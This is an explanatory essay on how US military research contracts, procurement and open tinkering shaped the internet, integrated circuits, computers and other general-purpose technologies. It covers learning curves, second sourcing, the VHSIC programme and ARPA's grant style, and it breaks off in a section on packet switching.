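# How military funding and open tinkering shaped the internet and other general-purpose technologies

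## General-purpose technologies, military money and tinkering

Armed forces, especially those of the United States, paid for much of the early work on electronic computers, transistors, jet aircraft, nuclear reactors and the network that became the internet. Many of the uses that later mattered most came from university researchers, hobbyists and founders of small firms, whom the funders had not planned for. Economists and historians still disagree about how much credit military funding deserves relative to this tinkering.

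The internet, the best-known case, grew out of a computer network that the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began to build in the late 1960s. The US Defense Department had founded ARPA in 1958 to pay for long-range research. According to the economist Shane Greenstein (2011), in *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*, the department wanted a network that would keep working when an enemy cut a line, give remote access to expensive computers, and move data between machines that otherwise could not exchange it. Vernon Ruttan (2006), who gives the military more credit than most economists do, concedes in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* that neither the sponsors nor the designers expected personal and commercial e-mail to become the main use. By 2006, 73 percent of US households were online, and access fees alone came to $39 billion a year.

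Technologies developed under government management usually do poorly in commercial markets. Greenstein (2001) reviews the standard reasons in *Commercialization of the Internet*, including that government users tolerate features and costs that paying customers will not. The supersonic airliner, for example, met its engineering targets but could cover its running costs on only a few routes. By that reasoning, the internet had doubtful commercial prospects in 1992, since students and small computing staffs ran much of it for researchers on subsidised budgets. Yet its growth exceeded the forecasts of the most optimistic managers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that had taken it over in the mid-1980s. Greenstein attributes this partly to luck, because the World Wide Web arrived at the same time. Digitopoly's *Twenty years of the Commercial Internet* (2015) attributes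 it to "innovation from the edges", meaning that many people in many places tried out ideas with little or no central direction.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg worked out the idea of a general-purpose technology in a series of papers between 1989 and 1995. Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, gives its three traits:

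- Firms across a large number of industries use it.
- It keeps improving, so that costs fall and productivity rises in the industry that makes it.
- It leads the industries that use it to invent new products and processes of their own.

Electric power is the textbook example of a general-purpose technology. It was the main driver of US productivity growth from the early 1920s to the early 1960s, and computers and microprocessors took over that role in the early 1980s. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, puts artificial intelligence in the same class. The microwave oven, which came out of wartime radar research, is not a general-purpose technology, and Ruttan treats it as a secondary spin-off.

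The third trait causes the economic problem. For example, a better chip raises the payoff from redesigning a hearing aid, and a redesigned hearing aid raises the payoff from improving the chip. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this relation innovational complementarity. The chip maker and the hearing aid maker deal at arm's length, and the price of the chip divides the gain between them. Each firm pays the whole cost of its own research but collects only part of the benefit, so each invests too little in research.

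An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the two firms' joint gain is 3 × (*xy*)^(1/3), where *x* is the chip maker's research spending and *y* is the hearing-aid firm's, all in millions of dollars. The pair does best if each firm spends 1 million, which yields a joint gain of 3 million, or 1 million after costs. Now suppose the chip's price splits the gain evenly.

If the hearing-aid firm kept spending 1 million, the chip maker would cut its research to about 0.35 million, because beyond that its half of any further gain wouldn't cover the cost. The hearing-aid firm would then have a worse chip to work with and would cut its own spending, which would lead the chip maker to cut again. They settle at 0.125 million each, an eighth of the best amount, and the net gain drops to half a million. No other split of the gain does better. If the chip maker took the whole gain,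 the hearing-aid firm would spend nothing and the improved chip would have no use.

There is a second loss when a technology has many users. When the hearing-aid firm redesigns its product, the chip maker sells more chips and has more reason to improve them. Car makers and banks then get better chips too, but nobody pays the hearing-aid firm for that. Economists call a benefit that goes to people who didn't pay for the research a spillover. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that ordinary market dealings between makers and users may produce innovation that is "too little and too late".

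Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey objected in 2006 that earlier models of this kind rested on unrealistic assumptions, and they built one in which the technology comes out of basic research and the economy never settles into steady growth. They still reached a similar policy conclusion, that a government could tax the rest of the economy to subsidise the basic research. Ruttan infers that an efficient level of research on general-purpose technologies requires public investment.

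That inference does not show which part of government should pay. A health ministry's money would close the gap as well as a defence ministry's. Ruttan himself notes, for example, that for more than three decades from the late 1930s, private foundations and mostly civilian public agencies funded almost all the molecular genetics that led to commercial biotechnology. Paying the chip maker is also not enough to bring about new uses for chips. Cheaper chips raise the payoff from a new hearing aid, but somebody who understands hearing aids still has to design it.

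### Two ways the military pays

Military funding takes two forms, which have different effects. Under a research contract, the military pays people to find something out or build a prototype, and accepts that they may fail. In procurement, it buys finished products.

ARPA's network was a research project. Greenstein contrasts it with buying a rocket, where military experts deliberate at length and then specify the product's attributes in advance. ARPA's managers wanted ideas, designs and software, and they could not have described the result beforehand. They gave researchers long-term money and wide discretion over how to spend it.

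Military orders can help pay for civilian technology, as they did for Boeing's first jet airliner. Boeing's engineers began to consider a commercial jet in the late 1940s but doubted that early sales would cover its development cost. An Air Force order for a jet tanker to refuel B-52 bombers in flight solved the problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707. In his history, Ruttan gives procurement more weight than research because large early orders moved new products quickly down the learning curve, along which unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Losing a military competition can also lead to a civilian product. In 1965 Lockheed beat Boeing in a competition to design a large military transport, and Boeing turned its losing design into the 747.

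Buying to a specification can also produce a tool that meets every requirement but is miserable to use. In Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026), Klee Dienes, who flew medical evacuation helicopters for the US Army in Iraq, describes software that his unit received in 2009 for programming its radios. It opened on a blank screen with a menu of 17 numbered actions, each of which opened another window. When Dienes later worked on the contracting side, he recognised that this had happened because the cheapest acceptable bidder had gone down a list of 17 required items and delivered each one.

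### Tinkering, collective invention and user innovation

Tinkering means trying out changes and new uses of a technology on one's own initiative, without needing the permission of those who made or funded it. Two lines of research, one on how improvements pass from person to person and the other on who makes them, give the term a more definite meaning.

The economic historian Robert Allen (1983), in *Collective invention*, gave that name to a process in which people working on the same technology regularly share their improvements. He set it beside three more familiar sources of invention: universities and government-financed research centres, company laboratories, and individual inventors. His case was the mid-nineteenth-century iron industry of Cleveland, in the north of England, which Alessandro Nuvolari re-examines in *Open source software development*. When a firm there built a blast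 furnace of a new design and it ran more cheaply, the firm shared the details with its rivals through engineering societies, technical journals and private talk, and nobody patented them. The next firm to build went a little further in the same direction. Furnaces grew taller and their air blast hotter in many small steps, and they burned less fuel.

Allen explains why it was in competitors' interest to share this knowledge. No theory of the time could predict how a furnace would perform, so firms had to rely on one another's experience. The consulting engineers who designed the furnaces moved from firm to firm, and publishing results built their reputations. Most furnace owners also owned iron ore in the district or held the rights to mine it, and that ore became more valuable as the average furnace improved, whoever owned the furnace. These conditions are restrictive, but sharing is nevertheless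 common. Bessen and Nuvolari point to a growing body of evidence that inventors have shared knowledge since the nineteenth century and perhaps earlier.

Peter Meyer, in *Episodes of Collective Invention*, extended the idea from established firms to hobbyists and start-ups, with the examples of American steel from 1866 to 1885 and personal computers from 1975 to 1985. In his account, an episode begins with an invention or a change in legal restrictions. People experiment, share their results and form an industry, and the sharing stops if the new firms decide to keep their research secret. Computer hobbyists met at the Homebrew Computer Club. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Homebrew Computer Club*, Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak took their finished Apple I there instead of to the press.

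The second line of research comes from Eric von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), which classifies innovators by how they expect to benefit. User innovation is done by people or firms that expect to benefit from using a product, whereas manufacturers expect to benefit from selling it. The same company can be either. Boeing, for example, is a manufacturer when it improves an aeroplane for sale and a user when it improves a metal-forming machine for its own factory. In the studies von Hippel collected, between 10 and nearly 40 percent of users had developed or modified a product. About half of those studies were not designed to measure how common the practice is, so the range is rough.

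He also explains why users come up with uses that makers miss. Users know what a job requires and manufacturers know how to build things, and both kinds of knowledge are hard to pass on. Because people work with what they already know, users tend to invent products that do something new, while manufacturers tend to improve products whose purpose everyone already understands. A funding agency is in much the same position as a manufacturer, but further from the work. Many users then give their inventions away, because secrets leak, patents are worth little in many fields, and others often return an improved version. This sharing makes up for some of the loss in the Bresnahan-Trajtenberg argument, since users who benefit from other people's improvements have a reason to contribute their own even when nobody pays them.

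A single project can combine military funding and tinkering. Greenstein classes the early internet as collective invention, although its first funding came from the defence budget. ARPA's researchers were in effect tinkerers, who used the network they were building and shared the tools they made for themselves. But ARPA restricted who could join the network, which limited the uses people could discover.

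### Six technologies compared

Ruttan's book covers aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. In the table, satellite navigation represents the space industries. "Free use" means use without needing the funder's permission.

| Technology | Who paid early | Who experimented | When civilians gained free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Bell Telephone Laboratories, then the US Army (research) and defence buyers (procurement) | Engineers at Bell, Texas Instruments, Fairchild and other firms | 1950s, though defence buyers still took almost 80 percent of sales in 1960 |
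| Computers | US Army from 1943, later also the Navy and Air Force | University engineers, start-ups and IBM; hobbyists from the mid-1970s | 1950s for firms that could afford a machine, mid-1970s for individuals |
| Internet | ARPA from the late 1960s, NSF from the mid-1980s | University researchers and their students; commercial start-ups after the opening | First half of the 1990s |
| Aircraft | The Wright brothers and other inventors, then the armed forces | Self-taught builders at first, later manufacturers such as Boeing | From the start |
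| Nuclear power | US Army, then the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission | Government laboratories and a few large reactor makers | Never; reactors require a government licence |
| Satellite navigation | US Defense Department | Receiver makers and surveyors, later phone and software firms | 1980s, at full accuracy from 2000 |

The order of events differs from one technology to another. Early aircraft builders relied almost entirely on craft and engineering knowledge, and the military got involved later. A private telephone company's laboratory developed the transistor before the Army put money into it. The Defense Department built the whole satellite navigation system first, and the civilian payoff took decades. A 2019 study cited by Nextgov estimated the benefit to US private firms at $1.4 trillion since the 1980s, with about 90 percent of it coming after 2010.

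Nuclear power fits the definition of a general-purpose technology least well. Its main civilian product is electricity, which other plants already supplied, and Ruttan himself dates the end of commercial reactor experimentation to the mid-1960s. It is still useful for comparison because outsiders had the least room to experiment with it.

Six famous technologies are not enough to show how much military money mattered, because such tables leave out the failures. ARPA also funded a good deal of computer science research that fell short of its plans, and Greenstein (2011) gives artificial intelligence as an example.

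There are four competing views of this history. Ruttan and the economist Mariana Mazzucato argue that the state drove innovation by paying for risky early work that private investors would have avoided or taken up much later. The economic historian Robert Higgs and the biochemist Terence Kealey give the credit to markets and independent inventors, and argue that government spending largely displaces what private people would have done with the same resources. Greenstein and the economist David Mowery describe a sequence in which a technology is developed with public money and a wide range of firms and users then find uses for it. The historian David Noble argued that military money distorted technologies such as automated machine tools, steering them towards designs that suited the armed forces but served many civilian workshops badly.

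## The military as first customer for chips and computers

Ruttan thought that military orders did more for civilian technology than military research did. This is easiest to check in electronics, where sales figures go back almost to the start. The transistor is a small solid-state switch and amplifier that replaced the fragile vacuum tube. The integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. Early versions of both cost too much for most civilian products, but the US armed forces and NASA, the civilian space agency, bought them. By the 1970s, makers of calculators, watches and cars were also buying them.

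### How early orders cut costs

The learning curve expresses the fall in cost as a formula:

C(*x*) = C(1) × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the number of units made so far, C(1) is the cost of the first unit and C(*x*) is the cost of the *x*th. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−*b*), so a larger *b* means faster learning. A *b* of 0.32 gives a 20 percent fall per doubling, and a *b* of 0.51 gives 30 percent. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, reports that the economist John Tilton found falls of 20 to 30 percent for early semiconductor devices.

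Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024. After those doublings, a part that cost $100 at the start costs about $11 if its cost falls 20 percent per doubling, and about $3 if it falls 30 percent.

In the formula, cost falls with the number of units made, not with time, so a customer who orders early and in bulk brings the cost down sooner. If commercial buyers will pay no more than a quarter of the starting cost, cumulative output must first grow about 15-fold at the faster rate of learning, or 74-fold at the slower one. The manufacturer could reach that volume by selling at a loss, but rivals may enter before it has earned the loss back, and the commercial buyers may never turn up. A large military order removes most of that risk.

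Much of the learning in chip making consists of spoiling fewer chips. A factory processes several hundred identical circuits together on a thin disc of silicon (a wafer), and many come out defective. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in microelectronics, gives typical figures of about 9 in 100 circuits passing every test for a new type and 26 in 100 for a mature type. If processing costs are the same, a working chip of the mature type costs about a third as much as one of the new type. Larger wafers and cheaper assembly abroad reduced costs further. For one kind of memory chip in the 1970s, the price per bit fell 32 percent with each doubling, slightly more than the top of Tilton's range.

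### Who bought the first integrated circuits

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit sold in the country, for $4 million. The table gives Mowery's figures for later years. The column of government purchases is the government's share multiplied by total sales.

| Year | Total US sales ($ million) | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) | Computer makers' share | Industrial share | Consumer products' share |
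|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 43 | 35% | 9% | 1% |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | 149 | 44% | 16% | 4% |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | 241 | 36% | 30% | 15% |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | 208 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 15% |

Government spending on chips rose about sixtyfold between 1962 and 1974, but the government's share of the market fell by four-fifths because other buyers' spending grew much faster.

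The early shares are less certain than the table suggests. Slomovic gives the same total for 1965 but puts the government's share at 72 percent, falling to about half only in 1966. By her figures, the government bought about $111 million of the $140 million of integrated circuits shipped from 1962 to 1965.

The learning curve gives a rough idea of how much those orders lowered the cost of a circuit. If the government had bought nothing and private purchases had been the same, cumulative output by the end of 1965 would have been about a fifth of its actual level. At Tilton's rates, a circuit would then have cost 1.7 to 2.2 times as much. This estimate overstates the government's part because it treats dollars as units, although the military usually paid more per device. But it also understates that part because it assumes private buyers would have bought just as many circuits at the higher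 price, when they would have bought fewer.

The totals include purchases by NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Aviation Agency, so not all of the money was military. NASA's Apollo programme was one of the two big early customers. A civilian agency with a demanding enough project could therefore play the same role as the military.

Government buyers mattered less for semiconductors as a whole, which in the 1950s were mostly single transistors and diodes. The government share was 38 percent in 1955 and peaked at 48 percent in 1960, according to Commerce Department data in Slomovic. Texas Instruments, one of the largest makers, estimated the military and aerospace share at 50 percent in 1960. Ruttan's figure of almost 80 percent for that year therefore looks too high. Private customers bought at least half of the transistors and diodes through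 these years, but at first they bought no integrated circuits.

### Texas Instruments and the prospect of military orders

The armed forces wanted smaller and more reliable electronics because their equipment kept breaking down. A 1952 study found that tube problems kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. The number of active components in a bomber rose twelvefold between the B-17 of the Second World War and the B-58 of the 1950s, according to Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a booklet from the mid-1960s. Better components alone could not solve the problem, because many failures were in the connections between them.

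Each service paid for its own solution. The Navy and the National Bureau of Standards developed Tinkertoy, a mechanised production line for stacked modules, at a cost of about $5 million between 1950 and 1953. New ways of making transistors had overtaken it by the time it was finished. The Army spent $26 million on its Micromodule programme between 1957 and 1963, and the Navy paid for thin-film circuits. The Air Force preferred "molecular electronics", in which a single block of material would do the work of a whole circuit without containing parts corresponding to the old components.

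None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments, knew what the armed forces wanted but worked without government funding. On 28 August 1958 he demonstrated a working circuit in which every component was a semiconductor, and two weeks later he had a version on a single bar of germanium. Kilby built his circuits by hand, but Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, another young firm, then saw that a factory could make them in volume using Fairchild's planar process, a method for mass-producing transistors.

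Mowery compares the prospect of large military contracts to a prize. Texas Instruments risked its own money on a product that met clear military requirements for low weight, low power consumption, few failures, and operation in heat and radiation. The potential reward was large, since in the middle and late 1950s the armed forces paid about twice as much per device as private customers did. The company had already profited this way from the first silicon transistor, which it introduced in 1954. That transistor worked over the wide range of temperatures that the military required, which germanium could not do, and it had no competitor for three years.

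Scholars disagree about whether Texas Instruments, Kilby's employer, had only military buyers in mind. The economist Richard Levin, whose study Slomovic follows closely, concluded that it apparently did. Mowery points out that the firm knew of the commercial potential from the beginning and built a small computer to demonstrate it. Both may be right about different stages, since the armed forces were the only customers likely to pay the first prices.

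The Air Force's booklet claims much more, crediting both the chip's invention and its growth largely to Defense Department policy and Air Force management. The record supports the claim about growth. After Kilby's demonstration, the Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make silicon circuits for specific uses. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of its Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II missile. Those two decisions moved the chip into large-scale production. IBM, then the biggest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, had decided not to use integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers.

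A 1977 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quoted by Slomovic, found that "substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors" resulted directly from defence-sponsored projects. Defence research also produced far fewer patents than commercially funded research, and firms put a smaller share of the defence patents to commercial use.

In the late 1950s, federal money paid for nearly a quarter of the semiconductor industry's research, and most of that money went to established makers of electronic parts. Newer firms such as Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Transitron received only 22 percent of federal research contracts in 1959, yet they made 63 percent of semiconductor sales that year. Military purchasing officers were more willing than research managers to deal with them.

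### Rules that spread the know-how

Large military orders helped create a crowded semiconductor industry because several rules, some of them unrelated to defence, forced firms to share what they knew. Without those rules, the orders could easily have built up one or two protected suppliers.

Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, invented the transistor in late 1947. Managers at Bell feared that the military would classify it and keep it from civilian use. According to Slomovic, they told the armed forces about it only a week before they showed it to the public. The military did not classify the transistor, and the Army then spent heavily on developing it. By 1953, the Army's Signal Corps was funding about half of Bell's transistor work, as Ruttan reports.

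The armed forces also wanted other firms to learn how to make transistors. In September 1951 Bell held a symposium for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 university scientists, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. A second meeting in 1952, for firms that had paid a $25,000 licence fee, covered manufacturing and led to two thick volumes that people at Bell called "the Bible". Firms learned less from the 1952 meeting than its reputation suggests, because it covered the point-contact transistor. The better-designed junction transistor soon replaced it, and much of the manufacturing advice went out of date.

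AT&T had its own reason to keep licence fees low. The Justice Department had sued it in 1949 for abusing its monopoly, and high fees would have drawn attention to its power. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T agreed to confine its business to telecommunications, so it would not sell the transistor, which it had invented, commercially. It also licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates, asking for access to the licensee's patents in return. As a result, AT&T held cross-licences covering every patent in the industry.

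The military's own contribution was second sourcing, the rule that a supplier must enable another domestic firm to make an identical part. A missile designed around one firm's chip would be in trouble if that firm had production problems or left the business. The original supplier therefore had to hand over its designs and enough detail about its manufacturing process for the second firm's chips to match electrically and in function. Cleveland's iron makers had shared their furnace designs by choice, but chip makers had to share their designs and process details to get the order.

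Most suppliers seem not to have resented second sourcing, the practice of having another company make the same chip. A small firm with a new chip could reassure nervous customers by licensing a large, established company to make it as well. A small firm could also earn steady money as another company's second source while it built a market for its own products.

Openness to new suppliers also mattered. The US armed forces placed substantial orders with firms like Texas Instruments that had rarely or never supplied them, whereas Western European defence ministries bought mainly from their traditional contractors. The economist Franco Malerba, whom Mowery quotes, adds that US military programmes were larger, and that Britain was retreating from missiles and space just as the United States was expanding. He also notes that European contracts put more money into research at government and university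 laboratories, where few projects led to a product.

According to Mowery, this combination of easy entry and shared knowledge increased the number of technical approaches firms tried when nobody knew which would work. Competition then quickly eliminated the weaker ones. Five of the ten largest US makers of integrated circuits in 1975 had not been among the ten largest semiconductor firms in 1965. The evidence is not enough to separate the effects of military orders, second sourcing and the antitrust decree, because all three affected the same firms in the same years.

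### Computers

Early computers developed differently. Universities were at the centre, and the military funded research before it ordered machines. The first US electronic digital computer, ENIAC, was an Army project at the University of Pennsylvania to calculate artillery firing tables. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built it for about $750,000, and its operators had to rewire it for every new problem.

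The mathematician John von Neumann began advising the group in 1944, when it was already planning a successor called EDVAC. Their collaboration produced the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory along with its data, so it can be given a new task without being rewired. Von Neumann described the idea in a 1945 report, which circulated so widely that Army patent lawyers ruled the basic ideas unpatentable. Any university or company could then build a stored-program machine without paying for the idea, and nearly every later computer follows that design.

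The Army intended much of this openness. Minutes of an October 1945 meeting at its Ballistic Research Laboratory record a proposal to declassify ENIAC's logical and operating details as soon as the machine worked. Mowery notes that the British and Soviet militaries did not spread computer designs in the same way. He thinks US officers expected to need a large industry and many trained researchers, and saw that secrecy would prevent both.

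Von Neumann's next machine had the same effect on a larger scale. He built it at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with money from the Army, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the electronics firm RCA, and the machine began running in 1951. Government and academic laboratories received the technical plans and built their own versions, including ILLIAC, MANIAC, AVIDAC, ORACLE and JOHNIAC. The economist Kenneth Flamm counted at least 19 government-funded projects that produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955.

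Companies entered the computer business largely because of military demand. Ruttan attributes IBM's entry to the Korean War, and the company first called its 701 computer, dedicated in 1953, the Defense Calculator. IBM then supplied more than 50 large computers for the Air Force's Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network designed to detect hostile aircraft, choose interceptors and calculate the trajectories of anti-aircraft fire.

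SAGE had to respond to aircraft while they were still in the air, so its designers at MIT developed real-time computing, in which the machine keeps pace with outside events. They also developed core memory, which stores data in tiny magnetic rings. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) describes how both spread quickly through the computer industry. Ken Olsen, who had worked on SAGE, later founded Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading maker of smaller computers.

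The network also needed far more software than anyone had written before, and the RAND Corporation set up a division to write it. In 1956 that division became a separate company, the System Development Corporation. Air Force pay scales limited its salaries, so the company encouraged its programmers to take jobs elsewhere. Mowery describes it as a university of sorts for hundreds of programmers when academic computer science hardly existed. One veteran said in the early 1980s that a large data-processing project of the 1970s would quite likely have included somebody from SAGE.

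Flamm estimates that federal funds paid for 59 percent of the combined computer research spending of seven firms from 1949 to 1959. The firms were General Electric, IBM, Sperry Rand, AT&T, Raytheon, RCA and Computer Control Corporation. The figure excludes procurement, and nobody knows how much of the research the firms would have funded without federal money.

Government orders mattered even for computers aimed at business. IBM's planners expected to sell 250 of the IBM 650, a smaller commercial computer, including 50 to the federal government. That forecast influenced the decision to put the machine into full development. IBM ended up selling 1,800 and became the dominant seller of commercial computers.

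IBM's success also came from sales offices and factories it had built over decades of making office machines. Remington Rand had a better technical start, since it owned both the company that Eckert and Mauchly founded and Engineering Research Associates, a firm of former Navy codebreaking staff. But Remington Rand's lack of interest in commercial computers disappointed the founders of both firms. By 1966 the government accounted for no more than 10 percent of computers installed in the United States, although it remained the main customer for the fastest ones and bought more than 40 percent of them in 1972.

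### VHSIC and the end of the military's influence

By 1978 commercial buyers took more than 90 percent of the integrated circuits sold in the United States, so military orders could no longer move the industry far down its learning curve. If a customer buys a tenth of all the chips ever made, removing its orders raises the cost of a chip by only 3 to 6 percent at Tilton's learning rates.

Manufacturers had also lost interest in military work. The armed forces wanted chips that could withstand heat and radiation, insisted on separate testing, ordered in unpredictable quantities, and expected a firm to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Commercial customers asked for none of this. The next major advance, the microprocessor, grew out of work for calculator makers rather than a military requirement. By 1980 many military systems used chips at least ten years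 behind commercial ones, according to *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), the VHSIC Program Office's final account of the Defense Department's attempt to catch up.

That attempt was the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, which began in March 1980 and paid companies to develop two generations of advanced chips for weapons. The department planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the programme ran for ten years and cost about $918 million.

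The program had the usual early problems of making new chips, but too few orders to solve them. In May 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the six main contractors had produced only about half of their 29 planned types of chip by December 1984, most in small numbers. Several contractors were running up to 18 months late. Initial estimates were that less than 2 percent of the chips were usable and that each cost about $5,000.

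The department wanted the cost down to $500 by 1987. At Tilton's rates, a tenfold fall in cost takes between six and ten doublings of output, and nobody was ordering chips on that scale. So the department began to subsidize demand as well as supply, committing $148 million to help the designers of 38 weapons and other systems try out VHSIC chips. GAO advised against spending another $62 million on this before the chips had passed independent tests. The department disagreed, Congress moved to increase funding, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

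The subsidies produced few orders. Slomovic found in 1988 that only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving new circuit cards with VHSIC chips. Weapons programme managers did not want to risk using unproven and expensive parts. The Air Force and NASA had taken that risk in 1962 with the first integrated circuits. Slomovic suggests that officials had since become more cautious, because a failed experiment could break a budget and bring bad publicity.

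The department also now restricted commercial use of VHSIC chips and the methods for making them, because it feared the Soviet Union would copy them. But it wanted the technology to spread among defence contractors. The companies hoped to sell to the much larger civilian market and keep their methods from rivals. IBM avoided the sharing requirement by mixing VHSIC technology with its own proprietary designs, which the department could not force it to disclose. Intel refused to take part, and in 1988 it was preparing a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

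Opinions of the programme differ, partly because people had different goals for it. Mowery concludes that it failed to meet its objectives and showed how little influence the government had left in a commercial market. The VHSIC Program Office points to 38 working types of chip, the last of them with features as small as half a thousandth of a millimetre. It also claims credit for VHDL, a computer language for describing and simulating chip designs, which became an international standard. Leonard Weisberg estimated that the programme gave weapon designers advanced chips three to five years sooner, but he was not a neutral judge, because he had started it at the Defense Department and later joined the contractor Honeywell. Larry Sumney, its first director, called it a success but conceded that it had not met every objective people had set for it.

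The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) finds that VHSIC produced no major technical advances, and regards its main success as pushing US chip makers towards long-term research. The department had set out to get current chips into its weapons, and VHSIC fell well short of that goal. The programme's most durable product was probably VHDL, a design tool that commercial firms could use as easily as defence contractors could.

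The programme also used up money that could have gone elsewhere. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992), a panel that advised the Pentagon's research office, reported that VHSIC had absorbed nearly all of the Defense Department's silicon research funds in the 1980s. When the programme ended, so did most of the department's support for silicon research.

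## How defence research grants produced packet networks

In the 1960s, the computing office of ARPA, a Defense Department agency, funded computer researchers on loose terms. Its managers chose people they trusted, agreed on a broad goal and left the method to the researchers. This funding produced the ARPANET, a network of research computers that started in 1969, and then TCP/IP, the shared rules that computers on different networks use to exchange data. The department gave its VHSIC contractors much less freedom, telling them which chips to make and by when.

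### How ARPA's computing office gave out money

The office grew out of a military need for better command and control, the systems through which commanders get information and issue orders. President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for improvements in 1961. Lukasik, who directed ARPA in the early 1970s, writes in *Unpublished Autobiographical Essay of Steve Lukasik on His Accomplishments at ARPA* (2019) that the Pentagon official who gave the agency the job of improving command and control was thinking of nuclear forces.

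In 1962 ARPA put the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider in charge of the work. Most people then used a computer by handing in a stack of punched cards and coming back later for the results. Licklider wanted them to sit at a terminal and get answers at once, and he persuaded his superiors that commanders needed the same. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) cites interviews in which Licklider recalled "a great consonance of interest" between the researchers and the military.

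In Greenstein's account, a programme officer asked for a short, broad proposal, picked researchers he considered outstanding and paid for their laboratories with grants that were unusually large for computer science. He didn't ask for a particular invention by a particular date, and he often judged the results himself instead of sending them to outside reviewers. In return, the researchers had to attempt ambitious projects, attend certain conferences, document their results and share them with one another, and train students. Once the network existed, they also had to use what they had built. If a site's computer operators found a new program useless, they didn't install it, and Greenstein thinks this did more than any formal review to keep the work practical.

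Decisions were quick. Allan Blue, who administered the office's contracts, told an interviewer that a programme manager had to convince only two people, the head of the office and the director of ARPA. A researcher could be at work under a letter of intent by the next afternoon. The sums were small by Pentagon standards. Russell gives about $12 million for 1963, less than 5 percent of ARPA's budget, and The Conversation's *How the Internet was born* gives an estimate of about $19 million a year, with the smallest grants around $500,000. Charles Herzfeld, ARPA's director from 1965 to 1967, thought the low cost helped. In the interview *Charles Herzfeld*, he recalls that the work had no enemies because nobody much cared about it, and that ARPA could more or less guarantee the few years of money needed to attract good people.

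Nobody in 1963 could have listed the requirements for a computer network, so ARPA could not have bought one to a specification, as the armed forces bought rockets. Grant holders could also change course if they found a better goal halfway through, which contractors working to a specification usually can't.

The looser method sent most of the money to a few favoured centres, such as MIT, and relied heavily on the judgement of a handful of officials. It also made it hard to tell whether the armed forces were benefiting. By 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had lost confidence in ARPA, and his deputy wanted to close it. In an interview for DARPA (2007), Lukasik recalled the Pentagon's research chief complaining that ARPA had become the department's own National Science Foundation. In his essay, Lukasik more bluntly accused the computer scientists of "feathering their own nests" with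 command-and-control money.

Bonvillian takes the opposite view in *The Connected Science Model for Innovation*, presenting Licklider's office as the best example of how a government should organise research. He credits its small staff, its tolerance of failure and a succession of managers who shared one vision. But he draws these lessons from famous successes, including Edison's laboratory and wartime radar, and doesn't examine how often groups run the same way failed.

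### How packet switching works

A telephone call in the 1960s reserved a path through the exchanges for as long as it lasted, even during silences. This wastes capacity when computers communicate, because they send data in short bursts. If a hundred people at terminals each sent data 1 percent of the time, a hundred reserved lines would be idle 99 percent of the time. Two shared lines of the same speed could carry all the traffic at half their capacity, provided that something held the data briefly whenever more than two people sent at once.

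Packet switching makes this sharing possible. The sender divides a message into small addressed blocks, or packets, and each can take a different route. Small computers called switches store each packet briefly and pass it on.

In this invented example, a network has four switches, A, B, C and D, and a line joins every pair except A and D. A computer at A sends the 27 characters "REPAIR TEAM ARRIVES AT NOON" to a computer at D, in three packets of nine characters. Each packet begins with a header that gives the destination, the sender and the position of the packet's first character in the message.

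| Packet | Position in header | Text | Route taken | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | REPAIR TE | A–B–D | First |
| 2 | 10 | AM ARRIVE | A–B–C–D | Third |
| 3 | 19 | S AT NOON | A–C–D | Second |

Packet 1 passes through B, but the line from B to D then breaks while packet 2 is waiting at B. B has kept a copy of the packet, and when D doesn't confirm receipt, B sends the copy through C. It also reports the broken line to its neighbours, so A sends packet 3 through C from the start. Packet 3 overtakes packet 2, but the positions in the headers give the right order, and the message arrives intact. The switches do this without a central controller, and each needs only a record of which neighbour is currently the best next step towards D.

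### Baran and Davies

Two people had this idea separately, for different reasons. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, worked on it in the early 1960s with Air Force research money. He wanted American leaders to be able to order retaliation even after a Soviet first strike, because leaders who were sure of that would be under less pressure to fire first. His network had no centre to destroy, and each switch was linked to several others. If an attack had an even chance of cutting any one route, at least one of five independent routes would survive 97 percent of the time.

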